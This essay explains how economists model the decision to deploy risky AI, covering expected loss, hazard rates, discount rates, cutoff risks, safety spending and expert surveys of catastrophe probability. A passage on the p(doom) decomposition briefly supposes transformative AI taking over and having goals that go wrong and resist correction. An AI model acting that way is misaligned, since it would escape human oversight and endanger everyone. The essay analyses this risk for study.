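# How to model when firms and states deploy risky AI for its economic gains

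## The decision and its parts

A firm or government may have an AI system that can do valuable work but carries a small chance of very large harm. It can deploy the system now, deploy it later after more safety work, or never deploy it. Deployment here means putting the system to real use, even if only within the organization that built it. Economists and game theorists model the choice by comparing the gains and losses under each option to find which is best for the decision maker.

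Models of this decision borrow much from older economics. Since the 1970s, environmental economists have modeled catastrophes whose probability a planner can influence. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) applies their approach to an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, stronger models and safety research. Models of firms racing to develop a new technology date from around 1980. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) takes such a race between two firms and adds a disaster that would strike both at once.

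### Now, later or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence (roughly, AI far more capable than people) at once with never launching it. He then lets the launch date vary, because delay may leave time for research that makes the launch safer. In this timing model, never launching is the best choice only when the initial risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing.

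Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to a dangerous operation for a heart patient. Refusing surgery is also dangerous, and a patient who postpones it may get a better surgeon but may also die waiting. Bostrom has in mind a technology that might cure aging. The analogy fits a new coding assistant less well, because delaying its release loses the firm revenue but causes few deaths.

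*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how companies adopt AI and includes a pilot project as an option between full deployment and waiting. A developer can also postpone training instead of release. Using a single deployment date leaves out these options, but it keeps the arithmetic short.

### The terms, with everyday examples

An *expected loss* is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If a cyclist leaves a $1,000 bicycle at the station and has a 2% chance each year of having it stolen, the expected loss is $20 a year. This is the average over many such cyclists, each of whom loses either $1,000 or nothing in a given year. The figure is useful because the cyclist can compare it with the price of, say, a better lock.

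A *tail risk* is a small probability of a very large loss. Suppose a family has a 1-in-2,000 chance each year of losing a $400,000 house to fire. The expected loss is only $200 a year, but a fire would ruin the family, so it will pay an insurer more than that to take on the risk. The family also can't learn much about the risk from its own experience, because twenty years without a fire are almost equally likely whether the true chance is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 500.

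*Catastrophe* refers to the very large loss in a model, but its meaning varies widely. Gan uses it to mean an irreversible loss of human control over AI, Fudenberg and Koh use it for an event that permanently ends both firms' profits, and Bostrom uses it for the death of everyone. In the worked case below, it is a disaster that costs $500bn, which is far short of extinction.

A single probability is awkward for a danger that persists over time, so modelers use a *hazard*, the rate per month or year at which the catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. Bostrom's heart patient, for example, has a small chance of dying on any particular day, but the risk accumulates over many days. Gan gives the arithmetic for a hazard of 0.01 a month. Over twelve months it adds up to 0.12, which gives a chance of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%, that the catastrophe occurs at some point in the year.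 The chance is slightly below 12% because the catastrophe can occur only once.

Gan also separates the hazard of operating an existing system from the hazard of advancing to a stronger one. Pausing development removes the second hazard for as long as the pause lasts, but the first remains. Anyone estimating the benefit of waiting therefore needs to know which of these hazards the estimate covers.

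The *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which a decision maker gives later gains and losses less weight than present ones. Someone who values $100 today and $105 in a year equally discounts at 5%. People discount partly because they may die before a later gain arrives, and partly because they are impatient and care less about what comes later. Bostrom's model treats the chance of dying separately, as a hazard, so its discount rate covers only impatience. Including the chance of dying in the discount rate as well would count it twice.

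A *risk externality* is the part of the expected loss that falls on people other than the decision maker. Driving is the standard example. A new driver pays for their own insurance but also makes the roads more crowded and accidents more likely for everyone else. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic (2006), in *The Accident Externality from Driving*, estimated that one more typical driver in California raises other drivers' insurance costs in the state by a total of $1,725 to $3,239 a year. The new driver has no reason to consider those costs when deciding whether to buy a car.

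The last term is *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only its own choice. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) gives an example from ice hockey. Around 1969, many professional players went without helmets although they knew the danger. Some thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind. Going without helmets was an equilibrium because no player would change alone, but by the players' own account it was a bad one. A *common rule*, meaning a limit that binds every competitor at once, could have moved them all to an outcome they preferred.

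### The general rule

A decision maker deploys now if its gain from not waiting exceeds the fall in its own expected loss that waiting would bring. In symbols, deploy now if

G > (p₀ − p₁) × L

where G is the gain from deploying now instead of later, p₀ the probability of catastrophe if deployment happens now, p₁ the probability after the wait, and L the loss that the decision maker itself would bear.

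Deploying now is worth its benefits minus p₀ × L. Deploying later is worth its own, usually smaller, benefits minus p₁ × L. Subtracting the second value from the first gives the inequality in the rule. Never deploying is worth zero, so it is the best option when the other two both have negative value.

The right-hand side depends on how much the risk would fall during the wait. The level of risk matters for whether to deploy at all. If a year of work would not make a very dangerous system safer, there is no reason to wait a year, and the choice is between deploying now and never deploying. The same is true in Gan's model, which does not include money. In that model, a month's pause is worthwhile when the protection it adds to all later development exceeds the danger incurred during that month. If safety research does nothing, the pause only adds exposure to risk.

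The left-hand side is also a problem, because G is the difference between deploying now and deploying later, which can be small even when the technology is very valuable. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* describes a "waiting paradox" in which a company that expects much better AI next year finds AI as a whole more attractive but can find full deployment today relatively less so. This is most likely when the system it would install now is hard to replace. A large immediate payoff favors deploying now, as does whatever the company would learn from real use.

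Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find a related result in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model of a whole economy, a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly if a disaster would do large damage and the damage would increase with the technology's capability. Faster growth increases how much a disaster would destroy, and it makes the future benefits so large that a short delay reduces them only slightly.

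Acemoglu and Lensman's adoption rule has the same form as the inequality above. A sector of the economy should switch to the new technology once the extra output exceeds an expected loss, which they calculate from four quantities: the belief that the technology is dangerous, the rate at which the danger would appear if it exists, the chance that the sector could not switch back, and what it would lose if it could not. Waiting helps because each year in which no danger appears slightly weakens the belief that the technology is dangerous, although the technology itself gets no safer in their model.

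Other models treat waiting as time spent making the system safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can replace people in most or all intellectual work). In this model, safety rises with the time spent on research, at a diminishing rate. Assuming that waiting improves safety is convenient but somewhat optimistic, because a firm could shelve its system for a year and assign nobody to work on safety.

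### The worked case

The rule has six inputs. The table lists them with invented values that keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real system.

| Input | Value in the worked case |
|---|---|
| Gain from deploying now instead of in a year | $2bn to society, of which $1bn goes to the firm |
| Probability of disaster | 1% now, 0.25% after a year of safety work |
| Size of the loss | $500bn to society |
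| Timing of gains and losses | No discounting yet |
| Share that the decision maker bears | Society bears all of it; the firm has $50bn to lose |
| What rivals do | No rivals yet |

Take society first. If the firm deploys now, the expected loss is 1% of $500bn, or $5bn. After a year of safety work it is 0.25% of $500bn, or $1.25bn. Waiting therefore saves $3.75bn in expected loss and costs $2bn in forgone gains. Society should wait, and it comes out $1.75bn ahead. (The firm, which has much less to lose, reaches the opposite answer by the same rule.)

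Society's $2bn already includes the firm's $1bn, so adding the two to get $3bn would count the firm's part twice. This error would not change the answer here, but it would remove most of the margin.

Waiting is better for society only if it cuts the expected loss by more than the $2bn gain from deploying now. Comparing that gain with the whole $5bn expected loss is a more tempting error, though it happens to give the right answer with these numbers. If the year of safety work lowered the chance of disaster only to 0.7%, the expected loss from deploying now would still be $5bn, but waiting would save just 0.3% of $500bn, or $1.5bn, so society would do better to deploy at once. The break-even point is a fall of 0.4 percentage points. If the fall stays at 0.75 points, the disaster has to cost at least about $267bn for waiting to be worthwhile.

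Evaluating the option of never deploying requires one more number, the total value of the system once it is in use. Deploying after a year is better than never deploying if that value exceeds the remaining $1.25bn of expected loss. It seems to do so easily, since a single year of delay costs society $2bn.

Society's answer in the worked case depends on the 0.25%, the input for which a real analyst would have the least support. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. A company can estimate next year's revenue with some confidence and can at least argue about the size of a disaster, but the effect of a year's safety work on a disaster that has never happened is close to guesswork.

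### What such a model is for

People use these models to predict what firms and states will do, to advise a decision maker, and to compare policies. A number that is right for one purpose can be wrong for another.

Predicting a decision requires the decision maker's own estimates, even if they are mistaken. The economist James Heckman insists on separating what the decision maker knows from what the observing economist knows. In *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* (2010), he points out that people respond to the rewards they expect, which may differ from the ones they get. If the managers in the worked case believe that the chance of disaster is 0.1%, anyone predicting their behavior should use 0.1%, even if the true figure is 1%. Fudenberg and Koh are predicting behavior when they work out the conditions under which profit-maximizing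 firms would slow down without government intervention. They assume that firms count only their own lost profits from a disaster, and add that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of society's losses.

Advice requires the best available estimate of the true probability of catastrophe and a decision about whose losses count. Bostrom's paper gives such advice. It considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. This restriction matters a great deal when the catastrophe is extinction, and data on AI accidents cannot settle whether to accept it.

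Advice to wait for safety work also needs evidence that the work would reduce the chance of disaster. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) contrasts a policymaker deciding whether to carry an umbrella with one deciding whether to pay for a rain dance in a drought. The first needs to know only the chance of rain, while the second needs to know whether dancing *causes* rain. Choosing between deploying now and never is like the umbrella decision, because it requires only the chance of disaster. Choosing to wait for safety work is closer to the rain dance decision. A record showing that systems with longer testing had fewer accidents would not establish that the testing prevented accidents, because more careful firms may both test longer and build safer systems in the first place.

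Heckman revives a 1953 maxim of the economist Jacob Marschak, that many policy questions require only certain combinations of a model's quantities, which are often easier to determine than each quantity separately. In the worked case, society's answer depends only on the fall in probability multiplied by the size of the loss. An analyst may not know whether a year's work cuts the probability of a $500bn loss by 0.75 percentage points or that of a $250bn loss by 1.5 points, but the reduction in expected loss is $3.75bn either way. To predict the effect of a law that makes the firm pay for the damage, however, the analyst must know the size of the loss by itself, because the effect depends on whether the firm can pay.

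In a larger example, Gan compares rules for slowing AI development in a scenario that starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a judgment borrowed from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Many people would reject that figure, and Gan says the scenario's numbers are "not estimates". But when Gan reruns the scenario at 25, 10 and 5%, and scales the permitted level of hazard to match, the minimum productivity that safety research needs for the rules to work stays the same. That result therefore holds even for people who disagree widely about the risk. The model assumes that the company obeys its rule, so it can rank rules by what they would achieve if followed, but it can't predict whether anyone would follow them.

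## Finding the risk a single decision maker should accept

In the worked case, society does better to wait a year than to deploy now. That comparison doesn't settle whether the system is worth deploying at all, which depends on how high the risk is. A decision maker's *cutoff risk* is the highest probability of catastrophe at which it still prefers to deploy. In the simplest version of the problem, the only decision maker is what economists call a social planner, who counts everyone's gains and losses and has no rival.

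### Deriving the cutoff

Deploying is exactly as good as never deploying when the expected loss equals the gain. The probability at which this happens is

cutoff risk = gain from deploying ÷ what the catastrophe would destroy

Suppose the system in the worked case is worth $2bn a year to society for ten years, until something better replaces it. Deploying it now gains $20bn and a disaster costs $500bn, so the cutoff risk is 4%. The actual risk is 1%, so deploying now beats never deploying by $15bn. Deploying after a year of safety work gains $18bn minus an expected disaster loss of $1.25bn, or $16.75bn, so a planner who checks only that the risk is below the cutoff would deploy a year too early.

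If the catastrophe is human extinction, it also destroys the future that people would have had without AI. Let U₀ be the value of that future, U₁ the value of the future with AI if nothing goes wrong, and zero the value of extinction. Deploying with a probability of extinction p is worth (1 − p) × U₁, which exceeds U₀ as long as

p < 1 − U₀ / U₁

This is the same formula as before, because the gain is U₁ − U₀ and extinction destroys U₁. The cutoff is 50% if AI would make the future twice as good, and slightly under 5% if AI would make it 5% better. The main task is therefore to estimate how much better AI could make human life.

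### Jones's simple model

The economist Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, and in the journal article that followed, *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Catastrophe in both means that everyone dies. The simple model has a planner who can run a powerful AI for T years. Each year of running it raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a hazard δ of extinction, so that

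consumption = c₀ × e^(gT), and the probability of survival = e^(−δT)

For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. The survivors then keep their new standard of living for good.

One more year of AI is worth having as long as δ × v is no greater than g, where δ is the chance of losing everything, v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, and g is the extra growth. Multiplying δ by v weights the chance of losing everything by how much people would lose. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States. American policymakers value the life of a typical 40-year-old at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, while consumption per person is about $40,000.

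With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the planner should stop when v reaches 10. v starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as their consumption grows. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

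The answer depends heavily on γ. If γ is 1, v rises so slowly that the planner runs the AI for 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches 33%. If γ is 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, with people 57% richer and a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, it stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

Doubling the yearly risk to 2% changes all three answers to zero. The planner would have to stop when v reached 5, and v is already 6, so the AI should never run. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

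The model also assumes no growth without AI, which overstates the benefit of AI. *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, a forum post for effective altruists, adds 2% yearly growth outside the AI period and spreads the risk over time. In one of its cases, the length of time it is worth running the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

A model with a single planner also leaves out the conflict between rich and poor. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of only 2.5. With 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk, that person would want to run the AI, but the average American would want it off.

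### Why riches buy so little risk

In Jones's second model, a planner either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it, and adoption carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows at 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately (a "singularity"), and mortality either stays the same or falls by half. The cutoff risks are as follows.

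| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ = 2 and today's consumption is set at 1, a year of life at consumption c yields 7 − 1/c units of utility (well-being as economists measure it). That is 6 units today, and it can never exceed 7 however rich people become. Ordinary growth would close much of that gap even without AI. Jones's formula adds up utility over all future years, discounting later ones, and gives 325 units without AI, about 342 with 10% growth, and 350 with infinite consumption. The cutoff for infinite consumption is therefore 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%. If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and a planner offered infinite consumption should accept any risk short of certain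 extinction. Jones finds that unappealing, and most of the economics literature he draws on uses values of γ above 1.

The ceiling does not limit the gains from longer life in the same way, because longer life adds years instead of making each year slightly better. With 10% growth, halving mortality raises the total from 342 units to 458 and the cutoff from 4.9% to 29%. Jones describes mortality and extinction as "in the same units", since both are chances of dying. Bostrom's heart patient accepts a dangerous operation for the same reason. The discount rate also raises or lowers the cutoff, depending on whether AI lengthens lives.

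The high cutoffs in the last two columns apply only if the AI doubles life expectancy to 200 years and that gain is impossible without the risky system. If safer, narrower AI tools could deliver half the medical progress, the planner should credit the risky system only with the other half.

A more basic objection is that extinction may be worse than the individual deaths it involves. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because each individual faces the same odds. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suggest one reason for this view: when individuals die, others can have children and the species continues, but nothing makes up for the loss of everyone.

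### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A planner who cannot stop AI can still pay to make it safer. In the worked case, a program that cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.25% is worth up to $3.75bn. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) makes the same calculation for extinction. It starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its yearly output in response to a disease with a death rate of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person ($85,000). Spending that amount over the ten or twenty years before the danger arrives would take 5–10% of income a year.

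The best amount to spend on reducing the risk depends on how much spending reduces it, as well as on willingness to pay. In the model, the extinction risk at the end of ten years is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. With these values and no weight on future generations, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

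Jones also derives the condition for spending nothing. It is best to spend nothing if

effectiveness × years of spending × willingness to pay < 1

The first term is the share of the removable risk that a year's output would eliminate, and the last is the value, in years of output, of removing all of that risk. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If the extinction risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and the right budget would be zero. A fivefold drop in effectiveness would also make the right budget zero.

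Since nobody knows these values, Jones drew them at random ten million times, with the risk between 0 and 2% and the other inputs over similarly wide ranges. The average optimal budget was 8.1% of output. It was zero in 33% of the runs and at least 1% in 65%. Raising the maximum risk to 10% increased the average to 20.7%. Large budgets are therefore optimal under many different combinations of inputs, but we can't conclude that they are probably right, because the ranges are themselves assumptions. There is almost no evidence for the effectiveness range, as Gan found for safety research in general.

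Growiec and Prettner calculate how much consumption people would give up to remove the risk entirely. They study transformative AI, meaning machines that outperform people at every economically valuable task and so take over the important decisions. They use γ = 1, the most risk-tolerant case in Jones's table. With a 3% discount rate and 30% yearly growth, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The planner would give up 25% to avoid a 1% chance of extinction now and a further 1% chance fifty years later.

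The paper also considers a much smaller hazard, which builds up as the economy grows but stays below a tiny ceiling. The paper puts that ceiling at one in a million a year, but its results fit one in 100,000. Avoiding this hazard is worth about 1% of consumption a year. These shares are so large partly because the imagined AI economy is so rich. Giving up a quarter of consumption hurts little when consumption grows by 30% a year, and extinction would mean losing all that future wealth.

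### Estimates of the probability

None of these calculations supplies the probability of catastrophe. It has to come from judgment, and researchers collect such judgments in several ways.

The largest surveys ask many specialists once. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023. The 1,321 who were asked for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among the audience of a Harvard event, who answered a reworded version of the question. People who attend an event about AI risk are not a random sample.

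Researchers can question the same people repeatedly in a standing panel and ask for forecasts under stated conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Experts gave a 62% chance by 2050 to an event closer in size to the one in the worked case, an AI-driven disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100bn of damage. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, gave it 70%.

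In a third method, called Delphi, experts give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and revise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that its expert panel rated each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic harm. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many risk-management frameworks classify a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". This is also a cutoff, but it ignores what society would gain by accepting the risk.

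The researchers' median of 5% is almost equal to Jones's cutoff of 4.9% for γ = 2 and 10% growth. A 5% risk would be too high to justify deployment at γ = 3, but well below the cutoff if AI also halved mortality. The mean is arguably the better number because expected value is linear in the probability. A planner who trusts every respondent equally should therefore average their answers, even though a few very high ones pull the average up. At the mean of 16.2%, the planner rejects faster growth alone unless γ is close to 1, but still accepts faster growth with halved mortality.

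Comparing a survey answer with a cutoff is fair only if both refer to the same event. The panel's 10% covers disasters that most of humanity would survive. By Jones's accounting, a 10% chance of losing a tenth of humanity is as bad as a 1% chance of extinction, which is below every cutoff in the table. The panel's answer is equivalent to an extinction risk above 1%, since some of the disasters it covers would kill far more than a tenth of humanity.

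The condition matters as well. A cutoff applies to the risk *if the planner deploys*, whereas most surveys ask for the overall chance, which includes futures in which nobody builds the dangerous system. Growiec and Prettner break the overall chance of doom into four parts:

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over, p₃ that its goals conflict with human survival from the start, and p₄ that its goals begin well but go wrong later and resist correction. One illustration sets p₁ at 20% and the others at 10% each, which reproduces the superforecasters' very low estimate of 0.38% for the overall chance of doom. The chance of doom *once AI has taken over* is then 19%, so someone can give a tiny overall estimate and still think that deploying such a system would be a terrible gamble.

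Experts disagree widely even when they answer the same question. The individual estimates listed by Growiec and Prettner range from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) through 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that only about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which is lost when each estimate is given as a single number. Part of the disagreement comes from different views of the technology. Growiec and Prettner, citing *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), describe one camp of experts that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

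Careless reporting can also add errors. The panel's organizers once presented 23% as the experts' probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. Critics pointed out in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) that the experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario best matched events. The organizers corrected the report.

The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such figures make guesses with no data behind them look scientific. Her example is an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. She is right that nobody has measured this probability, but a planner who deploys AI without naming a number is still acting as though the risk were below some cutoff.

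The Institute for Security and Technology's survey *Safety Takes a Back Seat* asked for that comparison directly. 61% of national security practitioners judged the chance of an AI catastrophe to be at or above their own threshold for pushing ahead to maintain American leadership in AI. This avoids matching one group's probability to another group's threshold, though the respondents may have had very different catastrophes in mind.

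### When the worst outcomes dominate

The worked case has only one possible disaster, of a fixed size. A real system could cause disasters of many sizes, and the expected loss then depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they get larger.

Suppose that, besides the 1% chance of losing $500bn, there is a 0.1% chance of losing $5tn, a 0.01% chance of losing $50tn and a 0.001% chance of losing $500tn, which is roughly all the wealth in the world. Each of these four risks adds $5bn to the expected loss. The total is $20bn, which equals the gain from deploying now, so the planner becomes indifferent between deploying now and never deploying. The largest loss adds as much as the smallest, although it is a thousand times less likely and experience could not confirm its probability. If each tenfold increase in the loss made it a hundred times less likely, the three larger losses together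 would add less than $0.6bn.

A distribution has a *fat tail* when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly in this way. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009, writing about climate change, that fat tails can overwhelm ordinary cost-benefit analysis. People have little experience of extreme outcomes, so they are unsure how wide the range of outcomes is, and that uncertainty fattens the tail. Because of diminishing returns, each dollar lost also reduces well-being more as people approach destitution. In the standard formulas with γ of 1 or more, well-being falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Combined with a fat tail, this makes the expected loss infinite, which implies that society should pay almost anything to reduce the danger.

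In the main reply, William Nordhaus, another climate economist, argued that Weitzman's result needs both a sufficiently fat tail and an unlimited loss of well-being. The second condition implies that society would give up nearly everything to remove a tiny chance of zero consumption, and no society behaves like that. If extinction counts as a very large but finite loss, the expected loss is also finite. Weitzman had already considered a limit on the loss, but argued that the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst sets it.

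Both have a point. Jones's model follows the reply by setting the value of being dead at zero and the value of a year of life today at six years' consumption, and gives usable cutoffs. But the modeler chooses the limit, and changing it can move a cutoff more than any survey of experts would.

### Finding the number that decides the answer

With γ = 1.5, a 3% discount rate and growth of 30%, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts transformative AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. Jones's planner accepts a 4.9% chance at γ = 2. Returns diminish faster in that case and the growth on offer is smaller, both of which should make Jones's planner more cautious than Growiec and Prettner's.

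The gap comes from the consumption level at which life becomes worth nothing. Growiec and Prettner set it at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. For someone who consumes $47,000 a year, subsistence would be a dollar a year. In their model, people today are therefore already very close to the ceiling on well-being, and AI can add almost nothing. A year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Replacing 430 with six and keeping every other input would raise their planner's cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%.

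Translating an abstract assumption into a familiar quantity exposes this kind of problem. Few people have a view on where a utility function should cross zero, but most can see that 430 years of consumption for one year of life is far more than anyone pays. The same change barely affects the willingness-to-pay estimates, which use γ = 1. The price of avoiding a 10% chance of extinction falls only from 87.5% to 80% of consumption. A modeler should therefore test each result separately, because an assumption that determines one may barely affect another.

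Another useful check is to find the value of each input at which the decision flips, then look for evidence of which side the true value is on. In Jones's simple model, the AI should never run once the yearly risk exceeds 1.67% (10% growth divided by 6). No survey can distinguish a 1% yearly risk from a 2% one, so the model cannot settle whether to run the AI, however precise its output looks. In the worked case with a single disaster, deploying now beats never deploying unless the system's total value falls from $20bn to below $5bn, so a rough estimate of that value is good enough. The analyst's time is better spent on possible disasters larger than $500bn, since adding three more lines to the list wiped out the entire gain.

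## Choosing a discount rate and a date

The worked case has so far treated a dollar lost in twenty years as equal to a dollar lost today. Suppose instead that the $500bn disaster strikes 20 years after deployment. A year of safety work still cuts society's expected loss by $3.75bn, but society gets that saving 20 years later and gives up the $2bn from early deployment almost at once. To compare the two, the planner divides the saving by (1 + r)^20, where r is the discount rate. At 2% the saving is worth $2.5bn today, so society should wait, but at 10% it is worth $0.56bn, so society should deploy now, even though the system and its dangers are the same.

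The answer flips at a rate of about 3.2%, which is well inside the range that governments use.

### Society, firms and people in office

A government choosing on society's behalf often builds its *social discount rate* from two parts:

rate = impatience + γ × growth in consumption per person

Growth matters because an extra dollar is worth less to richer people. The symbol γ has the same meaning as in Jones's models. With no impatience and 2% growth, the rate is 2% if γ is 1 and 4% if γ is 2, so the choice of γ alone can reverse the decision. Many philosophers would set impatience at zero because they think a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives. Others reply that such a low rate would require sacrifices that people don't want to make, as their saving shows. British Treasury guidance has long used 3.5%, with lower rates for effects more than 30 years away. American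 regulators have used rates from 2% to 7% at various times.

A firm discounts at its *cost of capital*, the return its lenders and shareholders demand, which is often around 10%. The argument is that investors could put their money elsewhere, so a project that earns less than the alternatives makes them poorer, even if it is useful to others.

An official or executive may care mainly about what happens while they hold the job. If an executive has a one-in-six chance of leaving each year and ignores everything after they leave, this is equivalent to a 20% discount rate. An official who cares only about the next election gives no weight to a disaster in year 20, whatever the discount rate. Owning shares can make an executive care about later disasters, but only those that investors foresee, because these lower the share price today.

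Ordinary people are even less patient. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future at about 33% a year on average, though with great uncertainty, while macroeconomic modelers use about 5%.

| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | What waiting saves, in today's money | Society's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No impatience, γ = 1, 2% growth | $2.52bn | Wait |
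| 3.5% | British Treasury guidance | $1.88bn | Deploy now |
| 5% | Models of whole economies | $1.41bn | Deploy now |
| 10% | A firm's cost of capital | $0.56bn | Deploy now |
| 20% | The executive who may leave | $0.10bn | Deploy now |
| 33% | Adults in experiments | $0.01bn | Deploy now |

Anyone predicting what a firm will do should use the firm's discount rate, but using that rate to advise society is a common mistake. Investors demand high returns partly because most businesses do badly in recessions, when people most need the money. Safety work is more like insurance because its benefits come when things would otherwise have gone wrong, which is a reason to use a lower rate.

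Another mistake is to discount a future loss without accounting for economic growth. If the economy grows by 2% a year, there will be more to destroy in 20 years, so a $500bn loss becomes about $743bn. With that growth included, waiting saves $2.1bn at a 5% discount rate instead of $1.41bn, so society should wait after all. The expectation that people will be richer is a reason to discount future money but not future deaths.

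### Does a higher risk of extinction make people careless?

Growiec and Prettner argue that extinction risk raises the discount rate. In their model, each year a person dies with probability m and humanity goes extinct with probability M. A selfish person discounts at roughly m + M, because either event would stop them from enjoying a later gain. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves can largely ignore m, since children replace the people who die. With a constant population, this person discounts at M alone. Having children doesn't protect against extinction, so M stays in the rate however altruistic people are.

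If people come to believe that extinction is more likely, they discount the future more heavily, and investments with distant benefits look worse to them. Paradoxically, this includes efforts to prevent extinction. In the worked case, a society that discounts at 2.5% for other reasons should wait to deploy. An unrelated 1% yearly risk of extinction raises the rate to about 3.5%, and the society should then deploy, because it may not be around to suffer the disaster.

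If every future year is equally good, and society discounts at 2% for reasons other than extinction risk, the whole future is worth 1 ÷ (0.02 + M) years of present welfare, where M is the yearly extinction risk. Cutting that risk by 0.1 percentage points adds 2.4 years if that was the entire risk, but only 1.1 years if the risk was 1% to begin with, so the paradox holds for a cut of this fixed size. But removing the whole risk is worth more when the risk is higher, at 2.4 years for a 0.1% risk and 16.7 years for a 1% risk. The value of halving the risk also rises with the initial risk, until that risk reaches about 2.8% a year.

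The paradox therefore applies to measures that remove a small, fixed part of a large danger, or that address one danger while others remain, but not to measures that remove most of the danger. Growiec and Prettner allow for this when they write that people might support an intervention if they believed it would lower the risk. Their other paper concludes that low-probability catastrophes justify large spending on safety. *The Paradox of Doom* derives the rise in impatience from theory and offers no data on whether people become less patient when they learn of an extinction risk.

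### Adopting a technology while learning about it

The discount rate also affects the best date for deployment. Acemoglu and Lensman study a planner who can move each sector of the economy to a new technology at a different time. In their model, a disaster is the discovery of harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks, and some sectors cannot switch back when it happens. In their example, the planner initially sees a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology would then be unable to switch back, and would suffer yearly damage of one to five times their output.

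If no disaster occurs, the planner's belief that the technology is dangerous falls from 20% to 8.4% after 20 years and 3.3% after 40. The planner first switches the sectors where misuse would do the least damage to the technology, then switches the others as this belief falls. Switching every sector at once would risk trapping half the economy in it before the planner had learned anything about the danger.

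With a discount rate of 4% and 2% growth under the old technology, their formula gives these shares of sectors using the new one:

| Years since the start | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

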